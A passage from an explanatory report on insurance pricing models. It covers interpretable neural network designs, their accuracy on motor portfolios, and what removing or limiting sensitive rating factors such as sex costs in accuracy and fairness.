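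A customer may care more about the price than about the claims. If the insurer charges what its model predicts, a valid change lowers the next premium even if it doesn't reduce the actual risk. Reliability affects whether the customer keeps the discount once the insurer has newer data. The study doesn't calculate premiums or test whether customers find the explanations helpful. It also warns that people without savings can't afford some changes, such as elevating a house.

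Actionability can conflict with the purpose of the GDPR right, which is to let people contest a decision. If an insurer has recorded the wrong date of birth, advice about braking will not reveal the mistake. The customer also needs to know that age affected the price, even though they cannot change their age. An insurer should therefore list the personal data it used and their main effects alongside any recommendations.

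### When explainability justifies removing an input

Explainability is a good reason to remove an input if the problem lies in the input itself. A chart of the network's behaviour would not explain how the hour of the quote relates to the risk. A risk score from an outside vendor raises a similar problem if the vendor will not disclose what goes into it. EIOPA recommends contract clauses, external audits and testing in such cases. If these don't help, the insurer cannot tell customers which facts changed their price.

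Near-duplicate inputs can also make explanations unstable. Suppose a car's weight and engine power carry almost the same information. The model may rely mostly on weight after one training run and mostly on power after the next, so a customer could get two different explanations for nearly the same price. Removing one of the inputs would make the explanation more stable with little loss of accuracy.

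The argument is much weaker if every input is clear and only their combination is hard to follow. Deleting half of the twenty factors behind the 95-trillion-row price table mentioned earlier would still leave almost 9.8 million rows. Keeping only five would leave 3,125, which a supervisor could read with patience, but the insurer would lose most of its information. A GLM without interactions stays readable with all twenty factors, so the network is opaque mainly because of how it combines its inputs rather than how many it has.

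A better explanation of the full model is often enough for customers. A few recalculated prices and a list of the data used are easy to understand and don't make the model less accurate. Supervisors need more, because averages and individual examples can miss an interaction between inputs that affects thousands of people. For supervisors, it makes more sense to limit how a network can combine inputs than to delete them, for example by giving the network a structure that people can read directly.

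## Neural networks restricted so that people can read them

Deleting an input costs more than limiting how it combines with others. Take the network that priced older and young drivers with ordinary and powerful cars, and suppose that its prices equal the true expected claims. With the four types of customer equally common, three restricted models would charge:

| Customer | Expected claims | Car deleted | Age and car as separate multipliers | Age, car and their pair |
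|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, ordinary car | 200 | 230 | 169 | 200 |
| Older, powerful car | 260 | 230 | 291 | 260 |
| Young, ordinary car | 300 | 450 | 331 | 300 |
| Young, powerful car | 600 | 450 | 569 | 600 |

A model that leaves out the car has an average error of 90. Separate multipliers of 1.96 for youth and 1.72 for a powerful car reduce it to 31. A four-cell table combining age and car power removes the error completely, and anyone can read it.

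Limiting how a model combines factors doesn't make a forbidden input lawful, and it doesn't in general remove proxy effects. In the first two-car example, the proxy effect comes from the type of car alone, so a model that treats every factor separately would still charge 180 and 120.

### One small network per factor

The Actuarial Neural Additive Model, which Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, developed for insurers, gives each rating factor its own small network and adds up the results. For claim frequency, the formula is:

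log μ = log v + β + Σ sᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each s is a network with a single factor as its input, so the insurer can draw its output as a curve. Each h is a network for one pair of factors, and the insurer can print its output as a two-way table or a heat map. No term in the model uses more than two factors.

Sparsity, meaning a small number of terms, comes from a selection procedure with three stages:

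1. Train ten models that contain only the single-factor curves, each from different random starting values. Rank the factors by how much their curves vary across customers, and drop those whose curves are nearly flat.
2. Add one pair at a time to the model with the remaining factors, and keep the pairs that most reduce the error on separate data.
3. Train all the chosen curves and pairs together.

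The analyst decides how many factors and pairs to keep. A pair can enter only if both of its factors were kept in the first stage, which saves computing time but can miss factors that matter only in combination. In the earlier example, diesel cars in the north and petrol cars in the south had the higher price, and neither region nor fuel had any effect on its own. The procedure would normally drop both factors and never test the pair. In that example the omission would prevent a proxy effect, but the procedure would also miss a genuine risk with the same pattern.

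To keep the curves smooth, training adds a penalty for sudden bends. At evenly spaced points a distance h apart, the penalty for a curve is:

ω × Σ | s(xᵢ₊₁) − 2s(xᵢ) + s(xᵢ₋₁) | ÷ h²

If the age curve has the values 0.10, 0.16 and 0.10 at ages 40, 41 and 42, the bend is |0.10 − 0.32 + 0.10| = 0.12. A straight line has no penalty. A larger ω produces smoother curves but can flatten a real turning point, as it did in one of the tests on simulated data. The penalty covers only the single-factor curves, so the effect of a pair of factors can still make the price jump from one age to the next.

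Monotonicity means that a price may move in only one direction as a factor increases. Laub and colleagues build this into the architecture. For a factor such as the Belgian bonus-malus level, which runs from 0 to 22 and is higher for drivers with a worse claims history, they replace the small network with a lattice. This is a row of grid points joined by straight lines, and no point may be lower than the one before. After every training step, an algorithm moves the values to the nearest set that satisfies the rule, so 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.10, 0.25 and 0.25. They use a two-dimensional grid with the same rule for any pair of factors that includes this one.

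The last penalty keeps the explanation stable. The model could move part of the age effect from the age curve into a table for age and vehicle age without changing any price, which would give the insurer two different explanations for the same tariff. Training therefore penalises overlap between a curve and the pairs that contain the same factor. Some overlap can remain because this is a penalty and not a fixed rule.

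### Turning the curves into a tariff

The insurer turns an age curve into a tariff column by taking the exponential of the curve's value at each age, which gives a multiplier. It does the same for each cell in the table for a pair of variables. A customer's expected frequency is then the base frequency multiplied by one number from each table, as in a GLM.

On a Belgian motor portfolio, the selection kept seven of eleven factors and added five pairs of factors. The seven were the policyholder's age, the bonus-malus level, the car's age, power and fuel, and the latitude and longitude of the home municipality. If the insurer groups each of the six numerical factors into ten bands, the complete tariff has 482 multipliers. An unrestricted network with the same seven factors and bands would need a table of two million prices. Banding changes the prices a little, so the insurer should measure the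 accuracy of the tariff it files as well as that of the original curves.

A supervisor who accepts GLM tariffs could review these tables with much the same methods. California's sequential analysis requirement would still be an obstacle, as it is for an ordinary network.

### Coefficients that change with the customer

Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, keep the formula of a GLM but let a network calculate the coefficients for each customer:

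log μ = log v + β₀ + β₁(x)x₁ + β₂(x)x₂ + … + β_q(x)x_q

The network receives all the factors and returns one coefficient per factor. If β₁, the coefficient of the first factor x₁, is the same for everyone, the first term is an ordinary GLM term. If β₁ changes only with x₁, the term is a curve in x₁. If it also changes with x₂, the two factors interact. Each coefficient can depend on any combination of factors, so the design restricts the form of the answer much more than the calculation behind it.

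Richman and Wüthrich suggest checking whether an input matters by adding a column of random numbers and recording how far its coefficients differ from zero. An input whose coefficients stay within the same range is a candidate for deletion. In an experiment with 100,000 simulated training records and eight inputs, they used an irrelevant input for this comparison. The method correctly identified another input as a candidate for deletion, even though that input had a 50% correlation with one that affected the outcome. On new data, the model's mean squared error was 1.0047, compared with 0.9955 for the true formula and 1.5274 for a GLM without added curves or interactions.

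An input with a coefficient of zero can still affect the price by changing the coefficients of other inputs. Richman and Wüthrich therefore recommend refitting the model without that input and checking that the error hardly changes. An insurer that only reports a zero coefficient for marital status hasn't shown that marital status has no effect on the price.

The split between the terms isn't unique either. Suppose the base price is 200 and a young driver with a powerful car is charged 600. Coefficients of 0.84 for youth and 0.26 for the car give that price, but so do 0.41 and 0.69. The driver would be told that the main reason was age in the first case and the car in the second. Richman and Wüthrich acknowledge the general problem and say that it did not appear in their tests, but a customer's explanation should not depend on the problem being absent.

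The coefficients can also come from a very large calculation. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) compared car insurance models, including a LocalGLMnet for claim frequency with eight hidden layers of 100 units each, which has 70,000 weights between the hidden layers alone. A reader can see each customer's coefficients but cannot tell from the weights why they differ from one customer to another.

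### Correcting an existing price

A combined actuarial neural network starts from another model's prediction and trains a network to correct it. Holvoet and colleagues write the result as follows, with μ₀ for the first model's prediction and c(x) for the network's correction:

μ = exp( w₀ × log μ₀ + w₁ × c(x) + b )

In the fixed version, both weights are 1 and b is 0, so the network multiplies the first prediction by e^c(x). For the 40-year-old man in the Singapore example, a correction of 0.10 would raise the expected frequency from 0.082 to 0.091. The insurer can show a supervisor the GLM price and the correction separately, although the reason for the correction stays hidden.

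In the flexible version, training also chooses the weights and b. If training sets w₀ to 0.9, the GLM's multiplier of 1.173 for men becomes 1.173^0.9, or 1.154, even before the network's correction, so the published table no longer gives the multipliers the insurer uses.

The first prediction can also come from boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, each reducing the remaining error, but then neither the trees nor the network is easy to read. If the first model is a GLM, an insurer could limit the correction to between 0.9 and 1.1, and a supervisor would at least know that nobody's expected claims differ from the GLM's prediction by more than about 10%. The network also needs the same input restrictions as the GLM, or a factor the insurer removed from the tariff could affect prices again through the correction.

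### Smooth and monotone prices without a readable network

ICEnet, a method by Richman and Wüthrich (2024), in *Smoothness and monotonicity constraints for neural networks using ICEnet*, restricts how prices may behave while leaving the network free to combine its inputs. For each policy, it creates copies that differ in only one factor. A 45-year-old driver's record might become a series of records for ages 18 to 90, with the same car and address. The network prices every copy, and training minimises a total of this kind:

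prediction error + λ₁ × roughness + λ₂ × steps in the wrong direction

Suppose the network prices the copies aged 30, 31 and 32 at 400, 380 and 390, and the price should fall with age over this range. The rise from 380 to 390 adds to the penalty. Because the penalty is calculated from each customer's own series of prices, training can detect a rise that occurs only for certain cars, which an average over all customers might hide.

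Insurers have practical reasons for such constraints. Richman and Wüthrich point out that it is hard to explain to a customer why the price rises one year and falls the next, and that answering such questions costs money. They also note that a higher sum insured should lead to a higher average cost per claim. An insurer could therefore let the rate per thousand vary with the sum insured and still discourage lower total prices for more cover.

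A penalty is weaker than a lattice because training can leave small violations where they improve the fit. An insurer also can't file an ICEnet as a complete set of curves and pair tables. An ICEnet can help an insurer meet a requirement that prices behave sensibly, but not a requirement that a person be able to follow the whole calculation.

### A GLM built from a network's behaviour

A surrogate GLM is a GLM that an insurer designs by studying a more complex model. Holvoet and colleagues begin with partial dependence, the average price at each value of a factor, and calculate it for single factors and for pairs. An algorithm groups values with similar effects into bands. They then fit GLMs with different combinations of the banded factors and choose the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

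BIC = k × log n − 2 × log-likelihood

Here k is the number of coefficients and n the number of records. With five sixths of the French data, about 557,000 records, each additional coefficient has to improve the log-likelihood by at least 6.6. The result is an ordinary table of multipliers, so the insurer can leave the network out of the quoting system.

*Detection of interacting variables for generalized linear models via neural networks* (Havrylenko and Heger, 2023) uses a neural network only to help the actuary find the interactions to include in a GLM, a search that otherwise takes a lot of time and expert judgement.

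### Accuracy of the additive model

Laub and colleagues compared their model with six others on two simulated datasets of 50,000 records each and on the Belgian portfolio of 163,212 policies. They kept 20% of each dataset for the final test. They measured error by the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The additive model in the table uses classical smooth curves, and the Explainable Boosting Machine builds its curves and pairwise terms from decision trees.

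| Model | Simulated, low noise | Simulated, high noise | Belgian claims (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 2.64 | 5.17 | 38.03 |
| Additive model | 1.69 | 4.28 | 38.40 |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | 1.80 | 4.45 | 38.01 |
| LocalGLMnet | 2.10 | 4.72 | 37.97 |
| Boosted trees | 1.72 | 4.57 | 37.98 |
| Plain network | 2.16 | 4.86 | 37.95 |
| Actuarial Neural Additive Model | 1.65 | 4.25 | 37.88 |

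The simulated test favours additive models. As Laub and colleagues acknowledge, the formula behind the data consists of two single-factor curves and three pairs, exactly the kinds of terms that these models contain. On the low-noise data, the classical additive model, given the same eight factors and three pairs, achieved more than 90% of the new model's improvement over the plain network. So most of the advantage there came from the additive structure and the selection of terms, and very little from using small networks for the curves. The simulated inputs were also independent of each other, which makes the right ones easier to identify than in a real portfolio. Even so, boosted trees had a lower average absolute error than the new model on both simulated datasets.

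The Belgian result is more useful because it comes from real claims, which were not designed to be additive. The improvement is 0.4% over the GLM and 0.2% over the plain network. These figures come from a single split of the data, with no statistical test of the differences. The GLM may also have been a weak baseline, because Laub and colleagues appear to have entered the numerical factors without bands or curves. The policyholder's age, for example, could then only have a straight-line effect on the logarithm of the claim frequency.

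### Accuracy of the combined networks and surrogates

Holvoet and colleagues split each of their four motor portfolios into six parts and used each part once as the test set. The next table gives the average Poisson deviance for claim frequency over the six tests. The combined networks are the flexible versions.

| Model | Australian | Belgian | French | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy records | 67,856 | 163,212 | 668,897 | 183,999 |
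| GLM | 0.3745 | 0.5319 | 0.2443 | 0.2701 |
| Boosted trees | 0.3740 | 0.5300 | 0.2407 | 0.2701 |
| Plain network | 0.3755 | 0.5327 | 0.2407 | 0.2718 |
| GLM with network correction | 0.3730 | 0.5294 | 0.2421 | 0.2701 |
| Boosted trees with network correction | 0.3726 | 0.5288 | 0.2394 | 0.2701 |

Correcting boosted trees with a network gave the lowest deviance on the first three portfolios. It improved on the GLM by 2.0% in France and by about half a percent in Australia and Belgium. A statistical test on one of the six parts of the Belgian data found no significant difference between the two corrected models, so an insurer there would lose little accuracy by starting from a GLM instead of boosted trees. For severity, no model was best on all four portfolios.

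The Belgian portfolio allows a rough comparison of the two studies. For claim counts, a difference in deviance is twice the difference in negative log-likelihood. The Actuarial Neural Additive Model therefore improved on its GLM by about 0.0030, and the corrected boosted trees improved on theirs by 0.0031. The readable model may have gained about as much as the opaque one, but Holvoet and colleagues used a stronger GLM, with bands for the numerical factors and an interaction between the driver's age and the car's power. Testing both models against the same GLM on the same policies would show whether their gains are similar.

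The surrogates lose most of the improvement. The figures below are frequency deviances on the first of the six test sets. Norway is missing because all its factors are categorical.

| Portfolio | GLM | Surrogate GLM | Boosted trees with network correction | Improvement the surrogate keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.3817 | 0.3805 | 0.3782 | 34% |
| Belgian | 0.5314 | 0.5308 | 0.5279 | 17% |
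| French | 0.2761 | 0.2738 | 0.2695 | 35% |

The surrogate beat the ordinary GLM in a statistical test only on the French data. For severity, its deviance was higher than the GLM's on the Belgian and French test sets, so the evidence for the method is much stronger for frequency.

An average can also hide large differences for unusual customers. For one French risk profile, a 72-year-old in Corsica with a powerful, nearly new diesel car and a very poor claims record, the corrected boosted trees predicted 0.519 claims a year and the surrogate 0.361, or 30% less. For a typical medium risk, they predicted 0.101 and 0.106. Holvoet and colleagues found that the surrogate slightly underestimated claims among the French customers with the highest predictions, so 0.361 is probably too low. The surrogate predicted total losses more accurately in two of the three portfolios. In Australia and Belgium,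 its total was within 1% of actual losses, while the corrected boosted trees were 2% and 3% too low. In France, the surrogate was 3% too low and the corrected boosted trees were within 1%.

### Why a readable model can keep up

A plain network must learn from noisy claims data that most combinations of factors do not matter. A model with seven curves and five pairs has that assumption built in, so it has fewer ways to fit random variation. Laub and colleagues suggest that the plain network did poorly on the simulated data because it overfitted. It received two irrelevant inputs that the selection procedure had removed from the additive models.

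Research outside insurance also suggests that interpretable models can predict well. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a penalty designed to correct flaws in a network's explanations also improved its predictions.

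The assumption fails when a risk depends on three factors together. If young drivers of powerful cars are especially expensive only in cities, a model limited to pairs spreads that cost over other young drivers, other powerful cars and other city residents. Large portfolios contain enough claims to reveal such effects. The results of Holvoet and colleagues fit this explanation, since the opaque combination gained most on the French portfolio, the largest, and nothing on the Norwegian one, which has four inputs. But the French data also differ in other ways, so portfolio size may not be the only reason.

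### A factor in many pairs

In the Belgian additive model, the car's age appears in its own curve and in three of the five pairs: with the policyholder's age, with fuel and with longitude. To see what happens when a customer replaces a two-year-old car with a ten-year-old one, a reader has to combine four tables. Suppose the changes for one customer are:

0.90 (own curve) × 1.06 (policyholder's age) × 0.97 (fuel) × 1.08 (longitude) = 1.00

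The curve shows a 10% reduction, but the customer's price stays the same. A supervisor who looks only at the curve would draw the wrong conclusion, even though every number in the tariff is correct. This is a realistic possibility, since Laub and colleagues found that the curves for the policyholder's age, the car's age, latitude and longitude lost importance once the pairs entered the model.

Longitude also appears in three pairs, with latitude, the car's age and its power. The pair with latitude makes sense, because together they give a location. It is much harder to explain why an older car should add more to the risk in the east of a country than in the west. Longitude may stand for traffic, road conditions or the kinds of people who live in an area, and the last possibility would call for a check for proxy discrimination.

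The French surrogate has eight single factors and nine pairs, five of which include the region. A customer's price is still the product of a base and 17 multipliers, so a clerk could calculate it by hand. But the effect of living in Corsica can't be given as a single number, because it depends on the driver's age, bonus-malus score, car brand, engine power and local population density.

An insurer can avoid much of this by allowing each factor in only one pair, so that a single table shows that factor's full effect, and by treating latitude and longitude as one map. This may reduce accuracy. If the insurer keeps more pairs, it should publish the combined effect for several typical customers alongside the curves.

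### A factor that is another model's output

A curve for a credit or telematics score is easy to draw even if the score comes from an opaque model. If the multiplier falls from 1.30 at a telematics score of 40 to 0.80 at a score of 90, a customer can see from the curve that a better score lowers the price, but not whether braking, speed or driving at night lowered the score. A monotone curve guarantees a lower price for a higher score, but the score itself could still fall when someone brakes more gently.

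Such a score can also bypass the limit on combinations. If the vendor's model combines forty inputs, the insurer's additive model includes all of those interactions through the score, although its own formula has only curves and pairs. An insurer could even use an unrestricted network's price as its only rating factor. The tariff would then have a single readable curve, which would not explain how the network set the price.

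The solution is to apply the same standard to the score. Suppose it starts at 100 and loses four points for each instance of harsh braking per 100 kilometres, and each lost point raises the price by about 1%. The insurer can then tell the customer that one more instance of harsh braking per 100 kilometres adds about 4% to the price. If the vendor will not disclose the formula, the insurer can use the measured braking, speed and driving times as separate factors.

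The Belgian bonus-malus level is also a score, since it condenses years of claims into a number from 0 to 22. It doesn't cause a comparable problem if drivers can look up the rules for moving up or down the scale.

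## What removing rating factors costs in accuracy

Removing a rating factor can have three costs:

- Prediction error: the model forecasts claims less accurately on average.
- Mispricing: some customers' prices move further from their own expected claims.
- Adverse selection: overcharged customers buy less cover or leave.

Most studies report prediction error, because calculating it requires only data on past policies and claims. Mispricing is harder to measure, since nobody observes a customer's expected claims directly. To measure selection, researchers need to know what customers did after prices changed.

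### Small prediction errors and large mispricing

As with the deviance, chance accounts for most of a pricing model's squared error. Mispricing adds to it:

average squared prediction error = chance variation in claims + average squared gap between price and expected claims

In the first two-car example, customers with d = 1 have expected claims of 200 and the others 100, whichever car they drive. If every claim costs 2,000 and nobody has more than one a year, the two groups' chances of a claim are 10% and 5%. Random variation alone then gives an average squared error of 275,000. The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) for three tariffs.

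| Tariff | Average squared gap from expected claims | RMSE | Increase in RMSE | Largest gap for any customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses d | 0 | 524.4 | | 0 |
| d deleted | 1,600 | 525.9 | 0.3% | 80 |
| d and type of car deleted | 2,500 | 526.8 | 0.5% | 50 |

Deleting d raises the RMSE by only 0.3%, but one customer in five then pays 80 too much or too little. Deleting the type of car as well raises the RMSE further but reduces the largest gap, because everyone now pays 150.

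Mispricing affects the RMSE even less when claims are rare and expensive. If each claim cost 10,000 and the groups' chances of a claim were 2% and 1%, every price in the table would stay the same, but deleting d would raise the RMSE by only 0.05%.

### Leaving out one group of variables at a time

The most direct way to measure what a factor contributes is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the errors. Maliar and Salanié (2024) did this in *Testing for Asymmetric Information in Insurance with Deep Learning*, using data on 6,333 French drivers from a 1989 survey, all of whom had held a licence for a year or less. Their network had two hidden layers of 16 units and jointly predicted whether a driver bought comprehensive cover or only the compulsory liability cover, and whether the driver had an at-fault claim.

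They retrained the network eight times, each time without one group of variables. Leaving out the car's age worsened the fit by far the most. The other groups that mattered were, in decreasing order of effect, the car's use (work or leisure), the driver's profession, how urban the area was, the driver's age and the driver's sex. Including the two remaining groups, region and the car's performance, did not improve the fit.

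This ranking is weak evidence about claims. Drivers of older cars are less likely to buy comprehensive cover, which probably explains much of the importance of the car's age. Only 434 drivers in the sample had an at-fault claim, so the 15% of the sample that Maliar and Salanié set aside for testing would contain about 65 of them. They also used those test drivers to choose the size of the network.

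A more general limitation of leave-out experiments is that a variable looks unimportant if another can replace it. Deleting either a driver's age or years of driving experience might reduce accuracy only a little, while deleting both could reduce it a lot. An insurer that faces several bans therefore has to test them together rather than add up the results of separate tests. In the French sample, experience could not replace age because every driver was new.

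### Driving data as a substitute for sex

In *Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data*, Duval, Boucher and Pigeon (2023) examined whether better data can make a sensitive factor unnecessary. They used a Canadian insurer's data on 117,268 contracts for 49,671 vehicles, along with 117.6 million trips recorded by devices in the cars. For each contract they calculated 71 numbers, such as the share of driving in each hour of the day and the share of trips with a top speed above 150 km/h.

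They fed these numbers and 11 conventional factors into a combined actuarial neural network, which uses a neural network to correct a simpler model. They then shuffled each input's values separately among the test contracts, 100 times per input, and recorded how much worse the predictions became. The driver's sex ranked only 70th in importance. Duval and colleagues concluded that driving data make sex useless as a rating factor.

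This is good evidence about prediction error, because a network that is barely affected by shuffling the values would predict about as well without them. It is less clear that the driving data caused sex to rank low. Duval and colleagues do not report how sex ranked in a network without those data, and sex already had one of the smaller effects in their simpler model.

The simpler model's results even suggest the opposite. It uses a GLM-like formula, with each factor rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable.

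| Factor | Coefficient without driving data | Coefficient with driving data |
|---|---|---|
| Male driver | −0.023 | −0.041 |
| Years licensed | −0.106 | −0.054 |

If half the drivers were men, adding driving data would lower the multiplier for a man from about 0.95 to 0.92. The data therefore replaced about half the effect of experience but made the effect of sex larger. One possible reason is that men's driving records looked riskier (with more fast trips, for example) but led to fewer claims than the same records would for women. The study did not test this explanation.

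The disagreement between the two models also matters for proxy discrimination, which can occur only if sex still helps to predict claims once the insurer has the driving data. The network's results suggest that sex hardly helps, while the simpler model's suggest that it helps a little.

The gain in accuracy from driving data was also modest. The next table shows how much each model reduced the Poisson deviance compared with a flat rate. These versions of the models take a vehicle's earlier claims into account.

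| Model | Conventional factors | Conventional factors and driving data |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler model | 5.36% | 5.79% |
| Combined network | 5.65% | 5.90% |

These figures understate what the devices contribute, because the conventional factors already included the distance actually driven. The results are encouraging for an insurer that must stop using sex as a rating factor, though they come from one Canadian company where sex predicted little to begin with.

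### Accuracy and group differences in the same portfolio

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) compares several ways of removing sex from a motor tariff. It models claims for material damage, and its larger dataset has 100,000 liability policies. The table shows its results for boosted trees.

| Price | RMSE | Women's average price ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|
| Sex included | 459.10 | 0.743 |
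| Sex deleted | 462.37 | 0.892 |
| Discrimination-free price | 461.30 | 0.885 |
| Inputs adjusted for sex | 465.78 | 0.946 |
| Combined model | 462.71 | 0.936 |

Deleting sex raised the RMSE by 0.7%. If each model had estimated expected claims exactly from its own inputs, the difference between their mean squared errors, about 3,000, would be the average squared difference between their prices. That corresponds to a typical change of 55 per policy. Real models are not exact, so 55 is only a rough guide, but it again illustrates that prices can change substantially when the RMSE rises by only a small percentage.

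In theory, no price that ignores sex can have a lower squared error than the true unawareness price. In the table, however, the discrimination-free price has a lower error than the model with sex deleted, so errors in fitting the models must be large enough to reverse the order. These errors may also explain differences of about one point between the other rows.

For the model labelled "inputs adjusted for sex", Boonen and colleagues replaced each permitted variable with the part of it that has no linear relationship with sex. This model nearly equalised men's and women's average prices but had the highest RMSE. For the combined model, they trained a small neural network to mix this model with another that corrects the claims data. An evolutionary algorithm generated 25 rounds of candidate networks and kept those that no other candidate beat on accuracy and three measures of fairness at once.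 The researchers chose one of these by giving weights of 30% each to accuracy, equality between groups and similar prices for similar customers, and 10% to the estimated effect of sex on an individual's price. The chosen model was about as accurate as a model that simply left out sex, and it brought men's and women's average prices closer together.

Both models have a legal problem. The adjustment subtracts one amount from a man's data and another from a woman's, so an insurer would have to know a new customer's sex to apply it. A man and a woman with identical data could then receive different prices. Boonen and colleagues describe the final predictions as free of gender, but the EU's unisex rule is unlikely to allow such price differences in individual quotes.

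The averages also don't show which customers pay more. Compared with the model that included sex, the models without it charged young women more and young men less. Boonen and colleagues suggest that older women raised the average cost of the female group, so young women subsidised both older women and young men. In their second dataset, with 17,001 policies, most of the redistribution was from younger to older customers of the same sex.

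The subsidy ran in the opposite direction in a third portfolio, of 64,515 comprehensive policies from France. Researchers compared six types of model on it and found that when the models ignored sex, men paid more than their expected claims and women paid less. When each model predicted claims costs directly, the distributions of men's and women's prices were an average of 20.2 apart with a GLM and 15.5 apart with boosted trees. Boosted trees also had the lower prediction error, so on these data the more accurate model produced smaller group differences. When the models multiplied frequency by severity instead, the distance was only slightly smaller with boosted trees (19.1) than with a GLM (20.0).

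An insurer that replaces a weak model with a better one using the same inputs can improve both accuracy and equality between groups. Once the model is as good as the data allow, making the groups more equal generally requires moving prices away from expected claims, which reduces accuracy.

### How alike tariff classes can be

Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, proved where the conflict between accurate pricing and anti-discrimination begins. They consider a tariff that sorts customers into classes and charges everyone in a class the same price. Removing a factor merges the classes that differed only in that factor. The merged class mixes protected groups more, so a customer's class reveals less about their protected attribute, but the price may fit each customer less well.

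They measure how much the classes differ in composition with Γ, which is twice the average squared distance between each class's composition and the whole portfolio's, weighted by class size. Γ is zero if all classes have the same composition. They measure mispricing with L, the average squared gap between prices and expected claims when the insurer chooses the best price for each class.

Suppose a tariff has four classes of equal size, and half of all customers belong to a protected group.

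| Class | Expected claims | Share in the protected group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20% |
| B | 100 | 60% |
| C | 120 | 80% |
| D | 200 | 40% |

The insurer can merge the classes in different ways:

| Tariff | Γ | L |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate classes | 0.200 | 0 |
| A and B merged | 0.120 | 0 |
| A, B and C merged | 0.013 | 67 |
| A and B merged, C and D merged | 0.040 | 800 |
| A, B and D merged | 0.120 | 1,667 |
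| One class for everybody | 0 | 1,700 |

Merging A and B loses no accuracy because their customers have the same expected claims. By the first theorem, a tariff with exactly one class for each level of expected claims has the smallest Γ of any tariff that prices everyone correctly. In the example, merging A and B reaches this minimum, which is 0.120. The minimum is zero only if expected claims and group membership are unrelated.

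Below the threshold, it matters greatly which classes the insurer merges. Adding C to A and B makes the classes almost identical in composition. Everyone in the merged class then pays 106.67, instead of 100 in A and B and 120 in C. Adding D instead does not reduce Γ, because D has the same composition as A and B together, and it causes 25 times as much mispricing. In the exact formulas Hansen and colleagues give for a merger, the increase in L depends on the difference between the two classes' expected claims, and the reduction in Γ depends on the difference between their compositions. The best candidates for merging are therefore classes with similar expected claims and different compositions.

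Their second theorem gives a minimum loss for any tariff below the threshold:

L ≥ δ² ÷ (4M) × (threshold − Γ)

Here δ is the smallest difference between two levels of expected claims. The regulator may measure group composition in a different population from the insurer's customers, such as everyone who might apply. M is an upper limit on the ratio of any customer type's share of that population to its share of the insurer's customers, and equals 1 if the two populations are the same.

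With δ = 20 and M = 1, merging A, B and C must cause a loss of at least 100 × (0.120 − 0.013), or about 11. The actual loss is 67. For a single class, the minimum is 12 and the actual loss is 1,700. The theorem proves that there is always a loss, but the minimum it gives can be far below the actual loss. Replacing the ¼ in the formula with a larger constant would make the bound false in some cases, because Hansen and colleagues found a case where the loss exactly equals the bound.

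Their own motor example has eight levels of expected claims, from 88 to 116, and three protected groups with average costs of 98.00, 100.76 and 105.72. They chose the numbers for illustration and merged neighbouring levels.

| Classes | Γ | L | Minimum L from the theorem | Average overpayment, cheapest group | Average overpayment, most expensive group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.116 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
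| 4 | 0.107 | 3.97 | 0.04 | 0.20 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 8.43 | 0.09 | 0.47 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 19.05 | 0.20 | 1.07 | −1.12 |

With two classes, a typical price differs by 4.4 from expected claims of about 101. This error is small, but Γ is still more than half its original value, and the cheapest group begins to subsidise the most expensive one.

An insurer may want to reverse such a subsidy by raising the price of one class and lowering that of another. With four classes, though not with two, this can bring every group's average overpayment back to zero, and L rises only from 3.97 to 4.20.

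The more similar the classes are in their mix of groups, the more their prices have to change to give each group the correct average price. Suppose two equally large groups have expected claims of 140 and 160 per person, and the tariff has two classes. The first class contains 55% of the cheaper group and 45% of the other, and the second class contains the rest. For each group to pay its own expected claims on average, the price must be 50 in the first class and 250 in the second. Every individual price would be wrong by 90 or 110. A regulator that demands both similar classes and correct average prices for each group could therefore get a tariff that badly misprices everyone.

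These results assume that the insurer knows each customer's expected claims, which no insurer can. With real data, some classes that appear to have the same expected claims will actually differ, so even mergers that should lose no accuracy may lose some.

### Limiting a factor instead of removing it

A partial limit can be much cheaper than a ban. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, propose a rule for customers who are identical except for a sensitive attribute: the lowest price must be at least a fraction α of the highest. The method finds the prices with the smallest squared error that meet this rule and cover each such set of customers' expected claims. Take customers with the same permitted data, half of whom have expected claims of 200 and half 100:

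| α | Higher price | Lower price | Average squared gap from expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 176 | 132 | 800 |
| 1.00 | 150 | 150 | 2,500 |

An α of 0.75 removes 56% of the price difference and causes 32% of the mispricing that a full ban would cause. This pattern is general when mispricing is measured by squared errors, because the last steps towards equality increase them the most. The average price at 0.75 is 154, slightly more than expected claims, because the method requires premiums to cover claims but allows a surplus. A supervisor could require an average of 150, which would give prices of about 171 and 129 and a squared gap of 816.

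The rule suits laws that limit a factor's effect, such as the American caps on age and tobacco in health insurance. It does not help where the law prohibits any difference, because even at α = 1 it produces the unawareness price, so proxy effects remain.

### Credit scores and the 2007 search for a fairer one

The best-known attempt to keep a factor's predictive power while reducing differences between groups involved credit-based insurance scores, which insurers calculate from a customer's credit history. In 2007, the US Federal Trade Commission reported that these scores predicted motor claims and that Black and Hispanic customers were over-represented among those with the lowest scores. Only a small part of the scores' predictive power came from acting as a proxy for race and ethnicity.

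The agency then tried to narrow the differences while keeping the score as predictive. It controlled for race, ethnicity and income when estimating the weights, and in other versions reduced the role of the credit variables that differed most between groups. None of these scores substantially narrowed the differences while predicting claims as well as the original.

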